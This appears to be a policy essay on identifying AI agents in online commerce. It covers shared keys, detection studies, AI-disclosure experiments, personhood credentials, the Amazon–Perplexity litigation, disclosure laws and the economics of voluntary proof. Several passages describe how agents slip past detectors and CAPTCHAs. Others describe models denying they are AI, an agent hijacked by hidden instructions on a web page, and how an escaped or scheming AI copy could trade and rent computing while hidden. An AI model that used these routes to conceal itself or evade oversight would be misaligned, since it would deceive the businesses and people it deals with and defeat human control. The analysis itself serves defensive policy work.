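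An agent doesn't always need to steal a key to use the same one as another agent, because several agents sometimes share one. A survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues found that 45.6 percent of organisations ran their agents on shared API keys, which work like passwords between programs. Only 21.9 percent treated each agent as having its own identity. API keys are different from signing keys, but sharing either kind causes the same problem. If one of thirty agents sharing a key cheats a shop, the shop can't tell which one did it, and cancelling the key stops all thirty.

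Under Web Bot Auth, some agents will probably share a key even when everyone follows the rules, because the keys belong to the company that provides the agents. Reyes's agent and a fraudster's agent at the same shopping service could both sign with the service's key. The shop could complain to the service, but it could not use the signature to refuse the fraudster's agent and still serve Reyes's. Meunier and Major advise operators to use separate keys for agents that they want websites to tell apart, but the shop can't force operators to do this.

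A shop can also accept a request from the right agent after someone else has taken control of that agent. Suppose Reyes's agent has a valid key and permission to buy one laptop. While comparing prices, it reads a web page with hidden instructions to send the laptop to a different locker. The agent follows them and signs the altered order itself, so the signature is genuine. Otsuka and colleagues write that even if a credential verifies what an agent is, it cannot guarantee what the agent will do.

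Attackers have already misused well-known AI services in this way. DataDome reports that they used ChatGPT's infrastructure for an SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database, and Meta's crawler to look for security holes in websites. A check of where these requests came from would probably have approved them, because they came from genuine ChatGPT and Meta systems.

A detailed record of authorisation limits the damage. If Reyes had approved a particular locker as well as a maximum price, the shop could refuse the altered order even though the signature was valid. The same limits would restrict an agent that schemed without an outside attacker, but they would not reveal its aims, and the agent could still pursue those aims through permitted purchases.

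Verifying every request uses computing power, and fetching a new key causes a delay, so a shop may verify an agent once and then give it a session token, a temporary pass for later requests. This can also weaken the check, because anyone who steals the token can act as the agent until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that the token last no longer, and allow no more, than the signature it is based on.

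Other sellers never ask for an identity. Gong notes that in decentralised finance, where people trade through programs on a public blockchain instead of banks, software can already use financial services without opening an account in anyone's name. An escaped copy of an AI with some cryptocurrency could trade there without a stolen key or a human posing as the customer.

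## How to tell when an AI has not identified itself

A shop can reject an agent whose signature is invalid. But human customers don't sign their requests, so an agent that omits its signature and uses the shop's ordinary website looks, at first, like a human customer, and the shop has no reason to refuse it.

Unidentified AI agents are already common. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) names four browsing agents (AI agents that operate a web browser) that don't take part in Web Bot Auth: OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern. Agents that do take part can choose which requests to sign, so an agent with a valid credential could leave a single purchase unsigned to keep it off its record.

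### Inside the customer's own browser

When Dana Reyes logs in to the shop, the shop gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request so that the shop can link those requests to her. If she then lets an agent take over the browser, the agent's clicks carry the same cookie and come from her laptop, over her home internet connection. The agent can also use her saved card. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity concerns an agent of this kind.

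In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) advises treating a logged-in session as evidence that somebody controls the account, not as proof that a human did the clicking. Trevor Butterworth of Indicio, which sells digital credentials, makes the same point with a hotel room key, according to Biometric Update's *Indicio*. The hotel knows that the key opened the door, but not who was holding it. Butterworth also cited a survey in which 68 percent of IT and security professionals could not tell an AI's actions from a person's.

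A visitor's connection to a website reveals little about whether the visitor is an AI agent. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) built test websites and recorded visits from six AI agents, older kinds of bot and some humans. They logged the encryption options that each visitor's software offered when opening a secure connection, which often reveal what the software is. Agents that drove Chrome on a local machine offered the same options as a person using Chrome, because they were using the same browser.

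Agents that run in the cloud tend to send their requests from data centres, which should make them easier to spot. ChatGPT Agent mostly did this, but the cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern sent their traffic through household internet connections, and only 1 or 2 percent of their addresses belonged to data centres.

### Asking the customer

In a chat or on the phone, a seller can ask whether the other party is an AI. Researchers have tested whether many models answer this truthfully, and the results depend heavily on what the operator told the model beforehand.

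Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, comes closest to measuring how often models volunteer that they are AI. He gave sixteen openly available models the role of a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a musician or a small business owner, then asked how they had acquired their knowledge and what its limits were, but never whether they were AIs. The models acknowledged being AI in 36.2 percent of answers when they had a professional role, compared with at least 99.8 percent when they did not. Models in the neurosurgeon role did so in only 3.8 percent of their first answers, and some described their medical school and surgical residency.

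The models could have answered truthfully without giving up the role. When Diep added a sentence telling the neurosurgeon persona to answer honestly if asked about its true nature, disclosure rose from 22.7 to 66.6 percent. A general instruction to prioritise honesty barely helped.

Asking an agent outright whether it is an AI works better, but operators can undermine this by giving the agent a human persona or telling it not to disclose. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) put twenty versions of the question "Are you an AI?" to six models. As plain assistants, most models disclosed nearly every time. When told to be a twenty-year-old woman called Jane, most disclosed less than half the time. When the instructions also forbade them to say they were AI, every model disclosed less than 1.5 percent of the time in text conversations. Adding a rule that the model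 must always disclose when asked still left disclosure below 25 percent.

*RealityTest* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, had people in 49 countries read or hear part of a conversation and reply with what they would say to find out whether the other party was human. Researchers usually write these questions themselves. Only 31 percent of the 3,152 replies asked directly. Others asked about the speaker's life or proposed a video call. The study then put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models in realistic roles, such as a bank's customer service agent. The text models disclosed that they were AI between 8 and 92 percent of the time, and the speech models between 10 and 57 percent. Disclosure rates could differ widely between two models from the same company. GPT-4o disclosed 13 percent of the time and GPT-5.1 86 percent.

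The wording of the question affected the answers more than the choice of model did, so a seller could improve its chances of getting an AI to disclose itself by finding the wording that works best. However, the AI's operator can undo this with a single instruction. In the models that had disclosed most often, "Never say you are AI" cut the disclosure rate to between 3 and 27 percent.

Criminals have good reason to tell an AI to pose as human. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, gave three commercial models a human persona and asked each one five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times per question. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the model was an AI.

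Asking will therefore find agents whose operators don't mind the seller knowing. All these experiments measured how far models follow an operator's instructions, and none tested a model with a reason of its own to hide. A scheming system might lie even if its operator had told it to be honest. Sellers also usually have no chance to ask an agent that fills in a web form, because it doesn't have a conversation with them.

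### Watching how the customer behaves

The best remaining clue is how a customer uses the page. Wang and colleagues built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop or post in a forum. Seven browsing agents completed about a thousand runs each, and 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers. The students moved the mouse in continuous curves, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. Several agents pasted text into forms. When Claude typed, it left less than a thousandth of a second between keystrokes.

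A classifier could use these habits to tell the seven agents from the students, and from one another, almost perfectly. It scored 0.999 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. But it had been trained on examples of all three tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Mistaking one agent for another also lowers this score, so it doesn't show how many humans a shop would have refused.

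Adding details of the browser and computer brought the score on unfamiliar tasks back to between 0.93 and 0.97. These scores may overstate how well the method works. The students used their own machines while several of the agents ran on the researchers', so the classifier could have learned in part to recognise the researchers' computers. That would not help it detect an agent running on a customer's laptop.

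Detection can also be too slow. Using behaviour alone, the classifier took roughly three minutes to reach its best performance, and the agents typically finished a task within that time. With the computer's details, it took about one minute.

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) give the clearest figures on how often detectors misclassify humans. They first trained four detectors to sort visitors into humans and bots, as most commercial products do, and then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser. Three of the detectors classified between 30 and 39 percent of these sessions as human. The fourth caught them all, but it relied on clues such as missing scroll events, which Choudhary and colleagues consider brittle. When they retrained detectors with "agent" as a third category, the detectors caught every agent and correctly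 recognised between 98.5 and 99.3 percent of the humans. A shop that refused every visitor not recognised as human would have turned away about one human in a hundred.

The detectors even caught agents that replayed recordings of real people's mouse movements, because the agents sent their commands to the browser through software called Playwright. Playwright doesn't produce the stream of tiny movements that a physical mouse produces before a click, or the signals that a mouse wheel sends when somebody scrolls.

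So the method detects a particular tool, and an agent can use a different one. Choudhary and colleagues did not test agents that control the mouse through the computer's operating system, which would be much harder to distinguish from a person using a real mouse. The people in their study were also doing an unusual task, solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles websites use to keep bots out). Two of the researchers work for a security company, Kontext. Neither this study nor *FP-Agent* measured errors on a working shop's traffic, where some customers use screen readers or password managers that fill in forms for them.

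Ready-made defences did worse than the laboratory classifiers. Fayolle and colleagues protected their test sites with CAPTCHAs, computational puzzles, Cloudflare's free tools and combinations of these. Two agents running on local machines, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past all of them when using Sonnet 4.5. Wang and colleagues found that Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked only one of the seven agents they tested, Manus, which appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots and had probably identified itself. Paid products may do better, but neither team tested them.

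Trying to hide doesn't always help an agent. Browser Use ran its stealth mode from its own cloud, and 98 percent of the IP addresses it used belonged to data centres. More of the defences stopped the stealth mode than stopped the ordinary version. Fayolle and colleagues report distinguishing all six agents from humans by combining network and browser details, though the human visits in their study came from only two laboratory machines.

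### What the errors cost

A shop whose detector is right most of the time can still refuse many people, because most customers are people. Suppose undeclared agents account for 5 percent of a shop's one million sessions, and its detector catches 90 percent of the agents and wrongly flags 2 percent of the humans. The shop refuses 45,000 of the 50,000 agents and 19,000 of the 950,000 humans, so about 30 percent of the sessions it refuses are human.

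The rarer the agents are, the worse this gets, even if the detector stays the same:

| Undeclared agents among one million sessions | Agents refused | Humans refused | Human share of those refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 90,000 | 18,000 | 17 percent |
| 5 percent | 45,000 | 19,000 | 30 percent |
| 1 percent | 9,000 | 19,800 | 69 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 900 | 19,980 | 96 percent |

Nobody knows which row describes a typical shop, because no count includes the agents that pass for human. With the error rates that Choudhary and colleagues measured, the shop would do better in the 5 percent case. It would refuse all 50,000 agents and between 6,650 and 14,250 humans, so 12 to 22 percent of those refused would be human. Those rates probably wouldn't hold outside the laboratory.

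Most of the agents a shop refused in this way would be shopping assistants like Reyes's, whose makers haven't tried hard to hide them. The 10 percent that the detector misses are also not a random sample. A hidden system that has found a way to imitate a physical mouse will probably get through nearly every time, and it can use the same trick at other shops that have the same detector. Refusing the agents a detector catches can therefore burden honest users of undeclared agents while barely hindering a capable escaped copy.

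### Making humans prove they are human

A shop could avoid having to guess whether a customer is an AI by asking everyone for a credential. AI agents would show one that identifies them, and humans would show a personhood credential, which proves that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. The shop would refuse anyone who had neither, however human they seemed.

Before issuing a credential, a government office or a company has to establish that the applicant is a living person who doesn't already have one. It might check a passport or scan the applicant's irises. The person's phone stores the credential. When a shop asks for proof, the phone uses cryptography to show that it holds a valid credential without handing it over. The phone can also give each shop its own pairwise pseudonym for the customer, which lets the shop enforce a rule of one account per person.

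The shop now refuses people who have no credential instead of people who move a mouse strangely. Some have no passport or suitable phone, and an iris scanner may not work for everyone. Others don't want to register with their government, perhaps for good reason, or come from a country whose credentials the shop doesn't accept. Somebody who relies on a carer to shop online may also have trouble, because the carer at the keyboard isn't the person the credential belongs to. If 3 percent of the human customers in the example had no credential, the shop would turn away 28,500 of them, compared with 19,000 with the detector.

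People can also lend their credentials. Reyes could prove that she is human, then hand the browser to her agent for the rest of the session. She might not think of this as cheating. The shop could ask for a face scan at the checkout, but she could complete the scan and let the agent continue. The credential shows that a person took part at some point, but not who chose the laptop.

People could also sell their personhood credentials. Fayolle and colleagues mention CAPTCHA farms, where badly paid workers solve the puzzles for bots, and a market in credentials could work in much the same way. If the issuer allows only one credential per person, somebody who wants a thousand false customers needs a thousand willing people. This is a serious obstacle to a Sybil attack but a much smaller one for an escaped copy, which may need to hire only one person as a front.

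### Limiting what any customer can do

When a service can't tell who is clicking, Loosemore recommends safeguards that apply whoever performs the action: a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the account holder before anything serious, a receipt, and a way to undo the result.

Biometric Update describes a hypothetical traveller, Sarah, who gave an AI assistant her airline login so that it could watch fares. One night the assistant spent 120,000 of her miles. Her husband might have asked for a flight, or somebody might have hijacked the account, and the airline can't tell which. Under Loosemore's approach, the airline wouldn't need to know, because it would message Sarah's phone before taking the miles and she could say no. The same message would stop a human thief who had stolen her password.

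The shop could likewise ask for confirmation of orders from the sessions its detector flags, instead of refusing 19,000 people. This would annoy them but wouldn't stop them from buying. The confirmation has to go somewhere the agent can't reach, though, because an agent that can read Reyes's email can also click the link in it.

An agent can get around a limit on single actions by splitting a large purchase into several small ones. If it spreads them over ten shops, each shop sees only its own part. A larger problem is that confirmation requests protect the account holder, and a hidden AI may be using its own account. If an escaped copy opened an account under a false name and rented computing power with its own cryptocurrency, it would receive the confirmation request and approve it. A spending cap would slow the copy down, but it could still do business without disclosing that it was an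 AI.

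## When businesses may refuse an unidentified agent and when they must

A shop doesn't need a special law to turn away an AI agent. Businesses can generally choose their customers as long as they don't discriminate on grounds such as race or disability, and those rules protect people, not software. But a shop might break them if it refused an agent that a blind customer needs to use its website. It is less clear what a shop can do about an agent that uses its website despite being refused. Amazon has spent more than a year disputing this with Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for its user.

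### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet runs on the customer's own computer. When a customer asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the customer's browser contacts Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, states that before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

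According to Amazon's complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome, to identify its agents, as Amazon's Conditions of Use require, and to respect Amazon's decisions about them.

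Amazon already knew whose account the assistant was using because the customer had logged in. It therefore had something close to thin identity and lacked only AI disclosure. Amazon wanted disclosure so it could refuse the agent, which gave Perplexity a good reason not to disclose.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's store while the case continued. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the federal law, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The order never took effect because an appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, put it on hold on 17 March, the day it was due to start, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping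 Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person or a legal entity such as a company. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Perplexity is a legal entity, but its servers had never contacted Amazon's, so it was the customer who had accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity.

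Two earlier cases involving Facebook had different outcomes. The Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent through Facebook, but it assumed without much analysis that the company itself had accessed the site. Another court declined to hold BrandTotal liable for a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. Comet's assistant did more than that extension, but the judges thought the absence of direct contact between the two companies' servers was decisive.

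The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused. Under Amazon's interpretation of the law, customers might have committed a crime by using an assistant to shop. Judge Milan Smith added that banning the assistant "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

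The ruling concerns only what counts as access under the two hacking laws, and the judges wrote that they were not establishing a new legal regime for AI agents. According to an article in the National Law Review, the result could be different if the AI company's own servers contacted the website, the agent acted without a specific instruction, the company controlled the login, or the agent got around a technical block.

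On 10 September, the full Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to reconsider. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The court's reasoning about tools would not obviously protect Perplexity against that claim, because employees are people.

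By 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026). No court has made a final ruling on whether Perplexity had to identify its agent.

### Contracts and technical blocks

The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Such terms can be a powerful alternative to the hacking laws. LinkedIn, for example, failed to persuade the same court that the CFAA barred the company hiQ from scraping public profiles. But a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban, as Ropes & Gray note.

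However, Amazon's contracts are mostly with its shoppers. This became awkward in September 2026, when Meta launched Muse, an assistant that can shop through its own browser. Amazon requires agents to include text that identifies them in their web requests, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*, and it complained that Muse did not. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse and showing Muse's users a message that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use. Those conditions bind the shopper and not Meta, as Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out, although all of Amazon's stated reasons were complaints about Meta.

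If Amazon can't establish a contract with the AI company, it may have to enforce its terms against its own customers by closing their accounts or even suing them, and neither option is attractive for a retailer. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that if more websites write terms of this kind, people could break them without knowing it, since hardly anyone reads the terms of every site they visit.

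Muse might also be easier to challenge under the hacking laws than Comet. It runs on a virtual machine (a computer simulated by software on a larger one) with its own browser, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*. If Meta operates that machine, Meta's equipment contacts Amazon directly, which is one of the facts the Ninth Circuit left open. Amazon declined to comment on whether it would take legal action.

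A website can also list its rules for automated visitors in a file called robots.txt. Search Engine Journal found that Amazon had used its file to ask 99 named agents to stay off the whole site. But the file identifies agents by their user-agent strings, and Meta hadn't published one for Muse. Agents can also ignore the file, because it is only a request.

That leaves technical blocking, such as limiting how many requests a visitor can make or looking for signs of automation. Amazon blocked Muse even though it didn't identify itself, so a large company can evidently recognise some unidentified agents. A small shop may find this harder, for the reasons given in the last section.

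Amazon can sue Perplexity because Perplexity has an address, money and a business to lose. If an escaped copy of an AI model opened an account under a false name, it would accept the same Conditions of Use, but Amazon would have nobody to sue when it broke them. A lawsuit might work against a criminal user if an investigator could find him.

### Which laws require disclosure

Some laws already require AI systems to identify themselves, but most of these only require the systems to tell people that they are AI.

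| Rule | Who must act | What it requires | Does it cover dealings between machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1), in application since 2 August 2026 | Providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people | Design the system so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | No |
| California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019 | People and companies that use bots online | Don't hide that a bot is a bot in order to deceive someone about a sale or an election | Not clearly |
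| Utah's AI disclosure law, as amended in 2025 | Businesses that use generative AI with consumers | Disclose it when a consumer clearly asks; members of licensed professions must do so unasked in high-risk conversations | No |
| Maine's chatbot law of 2025 | Businesses that use chatbots with consumers | Disclose the chatbot where a reasonable consumer might take it for a human | No |
| China's agent interconnection standards of 2026 | Nobody, because they are guidance | Follow common methods for identifying and connecting agents | Yes |

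Article 50 is the broadest of the binding rules. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Suppose Dana Reyes's agent phones a shop in Lyon to ask about a laptop. If a person answers, the company that provides the agent would probably have to make sure that person knows the caller is an AI. If the agent orders the laptop through the website and only software processes the order, Article 50(1) doesn't require the agent to disclose anything, so Brin's proposal matters most in transactions of this kind.

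California's law is narrower because it requires an intention to deceive. It defines a bot as an automated account in which a person carries out almost none of the activity. Reyes's account might not qualify if she did most of her own shopping and let an agent place one order. The law treats companies as persons, so it arguably protects shops as well as shoppers, but it is unclear whether an agent "deceives" a company when nobody there reads its messages.

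The laws in Utah and Maine protect consumers from businesses that use AI, whereas Amazon wanted protection from a consumer's AI. These laws don't require Reyes to tell a shop that she has sent an agent. None of the four binding laws in the table requires an agent to say who its principal is, or requires a shop to refuse an agent that doesn't.

China's seven standards are closer to Brin's idea because they deal with how agents identify themselves to one another. By July 2026 the authorities had issued more than 2,000 identity codes. But these are guiding standards, which give technical advice and, unlike China's mandatory national standards, are not binding. Registration in the state system that He and colleagues describe is also voluntary. A Chinese shop that served only agents with codes would therefore be following its own policy, and with a few thousand codes in circulation it would probably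 turn away most honest agents. The government could later make the codes compulsory, and it already has a working method for assigning them.

Businesses may generally serve whom they like without asking who the customer is. Banks are the main exception. Under know-your-customer rules, American banks must have procedures for refusing an applicant whose identity they can't establish, so an escaped copy can't lawfully open an account in its own name. The bank verifies Reyes's identity when she becomes a customer, but it has no general duty to identify every agent she later lets use her account.

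Sanctions law also requires refusal in some cases. An American business that sells to a buyer on the government's sanctions list can face a civil penalty even if it didn't know who the buyer was. An anonymous agent makes that mistake easier, so a seller of advanced chips has a legal reason to ask who the agent is buying for. But the law doesn't punish a business just for failing to ask for an agent's ID.

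### Making both sides take part

Arbel and colleagues would go much further by requiring agents to register and their counterparties to check that they had. The registration would connect an agent to an A-corp, a proposed kind of company that humans own and AIs run.

Requiring agents to register would do little by itself against the systems that most need to be identified. An honest company would register its agents because it could be punished otherwise, but an escaped copy has no owner for a court to fine. The second duty, to refuse unidentified agents, falls on banks, shops and cloud companies, which a government can find. It resembles the know-your-customer rules for banks, to which Arbel and colleagues compare thin identity.

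In their scheme, acting without registration has no legal effect. An A-corp acts only when an AI presents the A-corp's digital certificate. If an agent orders forty laptops on credit in an A-corp's name without presenting the certificate, the A-corp owes nothing, and a shop that ships the laptops without checking may never get paid.

A-corps that do register face other sanctions. One that causes harm has to pay damages from its own assets, which leaves its AIs with less money for computing power and anything else they want. Its human owners could also be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. More generally, Arbel and colleagues think the law should be able to revoke an AI's permissions and licences and confiscate its funds.

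The rule that an unsigned order has no legal effect gives a shop that sells on credit a strong incentive to check for a signature, but the incentive is much weaker for a company that gets paid first. If an escaped copy of an AI pays for a month of computing power in advance, the cloud company already has its money and may not care whether it could have enforced the contract. To make that company check, the law would also need to penalize serving an unregistered agent, such as with a fine larger than the profit from the sale.

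Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to adopt the system voluntarily. A voluntary registry could mostly attract the agents that least need watching. Registration lets an agent hold property and make contracts in its A-corp's name, but it also makes the agent's actions traceable to an owner. A careful owner with a well-behaved agent may accept this. The owner of an agent that is likely to defraud someone has the most to lose from being traceable, and can often get the same benefits by letting the agent use an ordinary person's account.

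A shop that refuses unregistered agents loses sales to competitors that accept them, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else, because hidden systems then have fewer places to do business. A mandate to refuse such agents would put competing shops under the same rule.

### Using identity rules against rivals

A company that decides which agents may enter its store can use that power to keep out competitors. Perplexity accused Amazon of doing this to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

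Amazon has advertising revenue and its own shopping assistant to protect. It earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, and it launched the assistant, Alexa for Shopping, in May 2026, according to The Paypers. A customer who shops through another company's agent sees fewer sponsored products, and perhaps none. Amazon also complained that outside agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages.

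Amazon's robots.txt file disallows both programs that collect text for training AI and an agent that Google calls GoogleAgent-Shopping. Amazon uses the name this agent provides to refuse it. But Brin's proposal relies on agents that identify themselves getting more business than those that don't. If identification mostly leads to refusal, even an honest developer will be tempted to make its agent look like Chrome.

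Amazon replies that an app that buys things for customers should operate openly and accept a seller's decision not to take part, as it says food delivery apps do with restaurants and online travel agencies do with airlines. The Paypers reports that Amazon's own Buy for Me feature, which buys from other companies' websites, identifies itself and lets brands opt out. Amazon also raised a security concern unrelated to advertising, saying that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta has said that Muse cannot see passwords, which are kept in secure storage.

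These explanations can both be true, and neither the court record so far nor the block on Muse shows which motive matters more. Other sellers can choose differently. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, said Muse would be able to complete purchases through its platform. A customer who wants to use Muse can therefore shop elsewhere, unless only Amazon sells what she wants.

A mandate could deal with part of the problem by separating how an agent is identified from whether a shop must serve it. A body independent of the large shops could issue the credentials, and the law could require dominant platforms to apply the same conditions to outside agents as to their own. Amazon could still turn away Muse for mishandling passwords, but it would have to hold Alexa to the same standard. This would limit a shop's freedom to choose its customers, and American competition law rarely forces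 even a large company to deal with a rival.

### Anonymous customers and foreign agents

A woman planning to leave a violent husband may want an agent to book a hotel without leaving a record he could find. Credentials that hide her name from the hotel, such as the split-knowledge codes described earlier, would help her as long as she trusts the organisations that can reveal it.

Letting agents keep their users' names private wouldn't help a journalist who suspects that a shop charges some customers more than others. She might send fifty agents that look like ordinary shoppers from different neighbourhoods and compare the prices. If each agent has to say that it is an AI, the shop can show all fifty the same price, even if it doesn't know who sent them. A mandate could exempt agents that only read public pages and apply to those that buy, borrow or sign contracts. The journalist could then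 do most of her work, although she might have trouble if the unfair price appeared only at the final step of a purchase.

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute supported Perplexity in the appeal and asked the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. The court rejected that reading. A mandate backed by criminal penalties for users would revive the judges' concern that someone could commit a crime by asking an assistant to go shopping. Penalties for companies that run agents or skip checks would mostly avoid this problem.

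Agents based abroad are harder to deal with because an operator may live in a country that has no registry, or one whose government has no interest in helping an American court. Laws can reach some foreign companies. Article 50, for example, applies to foreign providers that put AI systems on the European market. In another dispute over automated access, a New York judge largely refused to release Oxylabs, a Lithuanian data-scraping company, from a lawsuit by Reddit (Koenig 2026, *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims*). But the ruling offers little help against an operator whom nobody can name, because Oxylabs is a known company that could appear in court.

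The duty on counterparties is more useful in that situation, because an American cloud company would have to refuse an unregistered agent wherever its operator lived. The company would also have to decide which foreign registrations to accept. If it accepted all of them, a careless registry in any country could give any agent access. If it accepted only American registrations, it would turn away honest customers from most other countries, and other governments might treat American agents the same way.

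The duty also applies only in countries that impose it. An escaped copy that couldn't rent a computer in Virginia could try a company in a country without the mandate, paying in cryptocurrency if the company accepted it. Governments could forbid their own companies to supply chips to cloud providers that don't check customers' identities, but a provider that already had chips could keep renting computers to the copy until the chips wore out.

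## Why businesses would refuse, and what refusal costs a hidden system

Brin hoped that refusal would spread to a critical mass of businesses, and economists have an argument for why this could happen without a law. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that when sellers can prove the quality of their goods for free, buyers should take silence as a sign of low quality. The sellers with the best goods have the most to gain from proof. Once they provide it, the average quality among the remaining sellers falls, which gives the next-best sellers a reason to provide proof too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst sellers stay silent.

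The same could happen with AI agents. Suppose a shop deals with four equally common kinds of agent, whose orders cost it an average of $0, $20, $40 and $60 in fraud and disputed payments. The shop can't tell which group an agent belongs to unless the agent proves it, so it charges every agent that doesn't an extra $30, the overall average. Agents in the $0 and $20 groups would pay less if they proved their group. Once they do, the average cost of the remaining agents rises to $50, which gives the $40 agents a reason to prove their group too. The shop can then assume that any agent that hasn't done so belongs to the $60 group.

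A credential that only names an agent's principal wouldn't prove all this. But an agent whose principal can be billed or sued is probably a smaller risk, so the argument could still work with such a credential.

### Why silence may not look suspicious

Unravelling depends on cheap proof. If proof cost each agent $15, the $0 and $20 agents would still buy it, but the $40 agents would stay silent, because the $50 charge for silence is less than the $55 they would pay for proof and their own risk. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes it as an established result that when disclosure is costly, those below some threshold stay silent. A small cost may not matter, because it has to be large enough to offset the benefit of disclosing, as *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) notes. If proof cost $5, the $40 agents would buy it too.

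The shop also has to know that an unidentified agent could have proved its identity. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that unravelling fails when others don't know how much evidence somebody has and that person can't prove they have none. Many honest agents are in this position. If DataDome's estimate is roughly right, four in five agents have no identification that is hard to fake. And most customers who show no agent credential are people, so a shop can't conclude much from a missing credential.

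Shops also rarely charge customers according to risk, and mostly just accept or refuse each order. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains that when the receiver has only a few possible responses, some senders can withhold information without being treated worse, because a slightly better opinion of them wouldn't change the response. Suppose the shop earns $45 on each order before fraud and disputes, which cost it $30 on average when the agent is silent. The shop makes money by serving all the silent agents, so none of them has a reason to prove anything.

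The shop could change this by refusing every silent agent. If all the agents in the three better groups could prove themselves for free, its profit on one order from each of the four groups would rise from $60 to $75, because it would no longer serve the fourth group at a loss. But if only one in five of those agents could prove itself, the profit would fall to $15. With these numbers, refusal pays only if more than four in five of those agents have credentials. Their makers have little reason to get credentials until shops require them. A government campaign of the kind Brin wanted might help raise the share above that level.

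Other sellers don't want to ask who their customers are. A company that takes payment in advance has little reason to care, so checking identities can only lose it sales.

Honest customers may also have reasons to stay anonymous. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent shopped for wireless headphones by talking to a seller's agent for up to four turns. A buying agent needs information about its customer to shop well, but what it says can reveal how much the customer would pay, even if it never states a figure. A seller that also knows who the customer is can remember how much they would pay for the next sale.

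*Private Again* (2026) argues that anonymous agents protect people from discrimination by pricing algorithms, and that a retailer's refusal to serve agents amounts to a demand for identification. It compares this demand to the pass laws that required free Black people in colonial and antebellum America to carry papers. The comparison goes too far, since someone without papers could be jailed or sold, whereas a customer whose agent is refused can usually buy the goods herself. But fear of discrimination does give honest people a reason to withhold their identity, and the more of them do so, the less suspicious an unidentified agent looks. Pairwise pseudonyms would only partly address this fear, since a shop could still build a profile of a returning customer.

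Unravelling is often incomplete in practice. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) gives the example of nutrition labels. Makers of healthier food tend to label it voluntarily, but makers of less healthy food often don't, and mandatory labels change what people buy. If AI agents follow this pattern, the best-run services will show credentials, but many shops will keep serving agents that have none.

### Who refused agents in 2026

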